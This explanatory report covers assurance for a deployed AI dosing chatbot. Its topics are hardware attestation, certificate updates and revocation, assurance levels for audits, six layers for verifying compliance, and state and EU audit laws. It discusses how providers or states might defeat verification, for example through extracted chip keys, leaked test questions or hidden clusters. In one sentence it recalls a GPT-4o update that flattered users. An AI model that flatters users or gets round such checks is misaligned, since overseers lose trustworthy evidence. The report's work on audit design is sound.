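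The assessor then publishes reference values for the firmware, loader, weights, system prompt and filter in a transparency log, and the hospital's app compares them with each attestation report. The assessor also lists the assumptions, for example that nobody has extracted a key from the provider's chips and that the test questions are still secret. Someone has to be responsible for checking that each assumption still holds, or the hospital won't find out when one fails.

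An auditor needs more access than customers have. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have incident reports, records of decisions and versions of the model without guardrails, so they can see how bad the results could be if the guardrails failed. If a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors already do.

How often the assessor checks something should depend on how fast it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring settings automatically and continuously. A yearly visit would probably have missed OpenAI's short-lived update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

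### Updates, expiry and revocation

If every software change cancelled the certificate, the provider would put off security fixes. The hospital's scheme could treat changes differently:

- Firmware patch: the assessor confirms that the chip vendor signed it, then publishes a new reference value.
- Filter update: the assessor reruns the dosing questions through the new filter. The app could accept an urgent fix for 14 days in the meantime.
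- New weights or system prompt: the assessor repeats the full test and issues a new certificate.

In each case the assessor also withdraws the old reference value, so that the provider can't return to a version with a known flaw.

The certificate should expire after a few months even if the system stays the same, because doctors' questions and medical knowledge will change. The assessor also needs a way to revoke it early. The assessor could sign a short statement every day confirming that the certificate is still valid, and the app could refuse to send questions if the latest statement is more than 24 hours old. The provider couldn't hide a revocation by blocking the statements, because the app would stop without them. A day-long fault at the assessor would also stop the app. Allowing 48 hours would make that less likely, but would leave the hospital exposed to a bad model for up to a day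 longer.

If one server's key leaks, removing that server from the list is enough. Leaked test questions undermine the score, and a serious incident may undermine the whole certificate. The assessor can't wait for the reports that regulators receive, because those can take too long. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives a company up to 15 days to report that its model seriously harmed someone's health. The hospital's contract could require notice within hours.

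### The hospital's assurance case

An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses this method for ordinary software. The assessment for its *Software Security Code of Practice* breaks each principle into smaller claims. Vendors can check these themselves or ask an approved test facility to validate the evidence.

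Suppose the hospital wants to support this claim: "Until 31 March 2027, signed replies come from the tested model behind the approved filter, and, before filtering, that model gave dangerous answers to about 2 per cent of the test questions."

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is answering | Other weights would change the measurement | Attestation report for each session | Nobody has extracted a key from the chips |
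| The filter is on | The model can be reached only through the filter | Signature that includes the filter's measurement and settings | The measurement covers every setting that matters |
| The failure rate on the test is about 2 per cent | The auditor asked 500 secret questions and counted the failures | Signed score of 490 out of 500 and a record of every attempt | The auditor marked the answers correctly |
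| Nothing has since undermined these claims | Somebody is watching for changes and incidents | Daily status statement and incident reports | The provider reports incidents promptly |

The case doesn't yet show that doctors should use the chatbot. For that, the hospital needs to believe that its doctors ask questions similar to those in the tests, that the model behaves the same way outside tests, and that a 2 per cent failure rate is tolerable. Whether that rate is tolerable depends partly on how many dangerous answers the doctors notice. Without the filter, 10,000 dosing questions would produce 200 dangerous answers, and doctors who noticed 95 per cent of them would miss ten. Only the hospital can find out whether its doctors notice that many, for instance by giving them realistic wrong answers in a training exercise.

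### Two certificates

The evidence would support a certificate like this one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Signed replies come from the configuration listed here |
| Service | Dosing chatbot for the hospital's doctors, on 16 listed servers |
| Reference values | Final register 18fa, plus hashes of the system prompt, filter and settings |
| Test result | 490 of 500 secret questions answered safely on the first attempt, with the filter off and at temperature 0.3; plausible failure rate on such questions 1.1 to 3.6 per cent |
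| Verified by the assessor | Weights, software, settings and score |
| Taken on trust | The provider's account of how it trained the model |
| Assumptions | No extracted chip keys; no leaked questions; no serious flaw in the approved software |
| Not covered | Use by patients, errors in outside databases, the provider's other models, and whether any particular dose is right |
| Valid | Until 31 March 2027, with a status statement less than 24 hours old |

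A marketing department might prefer this version:

> Our AI is certified safe for healthcare. Tamper-proof hardware guarantees that we always run the audited model and that patient data never leaves our control.

The second certificate claims more than its evidence supports, even if all that evidence is genuine. "Our AI" includes models that nobody tested, and "safe" presents a score on 500 questions as a general property. "Tamper-proof" is a stronger claim than Intel makes, because Intel considers physical attacks out of scope. "Always" would require evidence about every server, but attestation covers only the servers that produced a report. "Never leaves" is false if the chatbot sends a query about a patient to an outside drug database. The certificate also has no expiry date, so the provider could still display it after replacing the model three times.

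### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far people can rely on an audit. The levels apply to audits of whole companies. Their costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor assumes | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks; ordinary queries to several versions, some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Intentional concealment; documents that don't match practice | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
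| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, logs, interviews | Samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
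| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Long-studied cryptography is sound | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for companies within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at these levels can find mistakes and carelessness, and at AAL-2 they can also reveal that a company published only its most favourable test results. Neither level is designed to catch a company that sets out to deceive its auditors.

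The hospital's certificate covers only one service, so printing "AAL-2" on it would be misleading. It does include one AAL-2 requirement, a check that the audited model is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to do this check with statistical signatures of the model's behaviour. Attestation would work better, because behavioural tests often fail to detect a quantised copy.

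AAL-4 is meant for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China. It requires hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs across the whole infrastructure, using open-source tools with mathematical proofs of correctness. Inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, destroying the chips in the process. Other teams would attack the verification system, and employees could earn bounties for revealing computing the company had not accounted for.

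The estimate of late 2027 for all this looks optimistic, and it already depended on large investments starting soon. Attackers with physical access can still extract keys from current servers, and in the first half of 2026 nobody had built the proposed network gateway or secure meters. AAL-3 may be late too, because its auditors need compute accounting good enough to rule out large undisclosed training runs. The organisational parts could start much sooner, since interviews and surprise inspections need no new technology.

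### Six layers of verification

A government that expects a rival to cheat can combine several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance, each of which could eventually be enough on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record what they run | Most detailed view of the work | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
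| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and trusted chips rerun samples of declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
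| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | One state can do it alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

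A cheater will attack the weakest of the four subgoals, such as the search for hidden clusters. Within a subgoal, though, the cheater has to get past every layer. If three layers each miss a violation 30 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three miss it in

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent

of cases. Now suppose all three rely on the same signing key, and the cheater has a 20 per cent chance of stealing it. Each layer might still fail 30 per cent of the time, but all three would now fail together in at least 20 per cent of cases. Adding a fourth device that used the same key would barely help.

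Staff are useful partly because they know things the equipment can't detect. A power meter can't detect a cluster in another city, but the electricians who wired the cluster know where it is. Staff can also explain intentions. An employee could tell the hospital's auditor that managers loosen the filter's settings whenever the service is busy, so the auditor would know to check whether the attestation covers those settings.

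The chance that someone reports a hidden site grows with the number of people who know about it. If each of 20 people independently had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. With five people it would be 23 per cent. A state could reduce both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how effective this layer would be.

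Legal protection for whistleblowers is uneven in the United States. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), California prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, while New York removed a similar section from its law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A verifier needs witnesses such as a data centre technician who notices racks missing from the inventory, but that technician may not qualify as a covered employee.

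### Certificates on offer now

The provider might show the hospital an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This 2023 standard applies the approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. Within a stated scope, an outside body checks that an organisation has policies for AI, assesses the risks and effects on people, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own work. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks. Because a certificate covers the management system, two certified companies could run chatbots with very different failure rates.

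HITRUST, an American organisation whose security certificates are common in healthcare, offers one for deployed AI systems. The certificate combines a general HITRUST security assessment with up to 44 AI-specific requirements, which cover threats such as poisoned training data and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. It is closer to what the hospital needs because it concerns a deployed system. But it is a security certificate, so a well-protected chatbot could earn it and still recommend dangerous doses.

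Either certificate could support the part of the hospital's assurance case that covers prompt incident reporting and careful handling of changes, but neither replaces a signed test score or shows which weights answered a particular question.

### What the law requires

Most of the rules so far concern large developers and catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports they require as identical. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to involve any. New York's original act required an annual independent audit, but Cooley reports that the state dropped this requirement in March 2026.

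*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose information about them, and government bodies can verify what they report. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in January 2028. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must describe any material failures to comply, along with the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The public and the state receive a redacted version.

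The hospital would learn little about its chatbot from these audits. They check whether a developer has complied with the act, mainly by publishing and following its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The act doesn't require hardware evidence. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An overdose given to one patient is far below that threshold. The act also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it doesn't cover a chatbot built on a smaller model.

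In September 2026, California passed two laws to regulate AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them, for instance after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. Companies don't have to hire one of these organizations. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The other law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

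In the EU, the AI Act's code of practice requires companies that sign it to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says a company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. As long as qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exemption could excuse many companies. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says companies may also comply with the Act by other means, and that the European Commission could start enforcing these rules in August 2026.

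The hospital could borrow two ideas from the code. Under the code, companies should document how a test environment differs from real use. When they assess a model's risks, they must also consider its most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use, which makes it harder to present the best-behaved version as typical.

Six American companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

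### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to certificates is that they will make people careless. A doctor who sees a "verified" badge beside a dose may check it less thoroughly, so a true statement about the software could lead to more overdoses. Supporters reply that clear assurance levels and exclusions show readers what remains unverified. That may be enough for the hospital's lawyers, but a doctor in a hurry won't read a list of exclusions. The app could display "approved software running" instead of "verified", and the hospital could test whether doctors catch fewer wrong doses when they see the badge.

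Cost matters less for large companies than for small ones. The Illinois audit rule applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost them less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. For a start-up with yearly revenue of $5 million, an AAL-1 audit would cost 6 to 12 per cent of revenue. If 100 hospitals shared the cost of that audit, each would pay $3,000 to $6,000. SB 813 requires the California agency to accept, where practicable, existing audit reports that meet its requirements, which would save companies from paying for the same work twice.

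Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them, even though, as Transparency Coalition points out, a single fraud can destroy an auditor's business. This happened to Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron despite that risk. Illinois and California both let developers pay their auditors, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. A developer could still choose an auditor known to be lenient, or replace a strict one the following year.

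Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3. They also propose a body to inspect auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law. A similar fee could pay for audits, with the state assigning the auditor.

An auditor with access to a company's secrets could leak them or carry ideas from one client to another. Working on the company's premises or running tests inside a TEE that releases only a score reduces that risk, but both also limit what the auditor can find. An auditor who receives only a score can't notice that all ten dangerous answers involved children. The hospital's scheme could let two named reviewers read the failed answers on the provider's premises without taking copies.

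Finally, a certificate based on attestation makes the hospital depend on a few chip vendors. Baker and colleagues' off-chip layers and AAL-4's inspections of sample chips are partly meant to address this, but neither is ready for hospital use. For now, the hospital can require separate evidence from the CPU and GPU vendors and have the assessor rerun a sample of replies on its own machines. NVIDIA is also one of the six companies that promised the White House they would hire an external auditor. That auditor could examine how NVIDIA protects the keys that every GPU certificate depends on, although the published commitments concern model safety and don't mention those keys.
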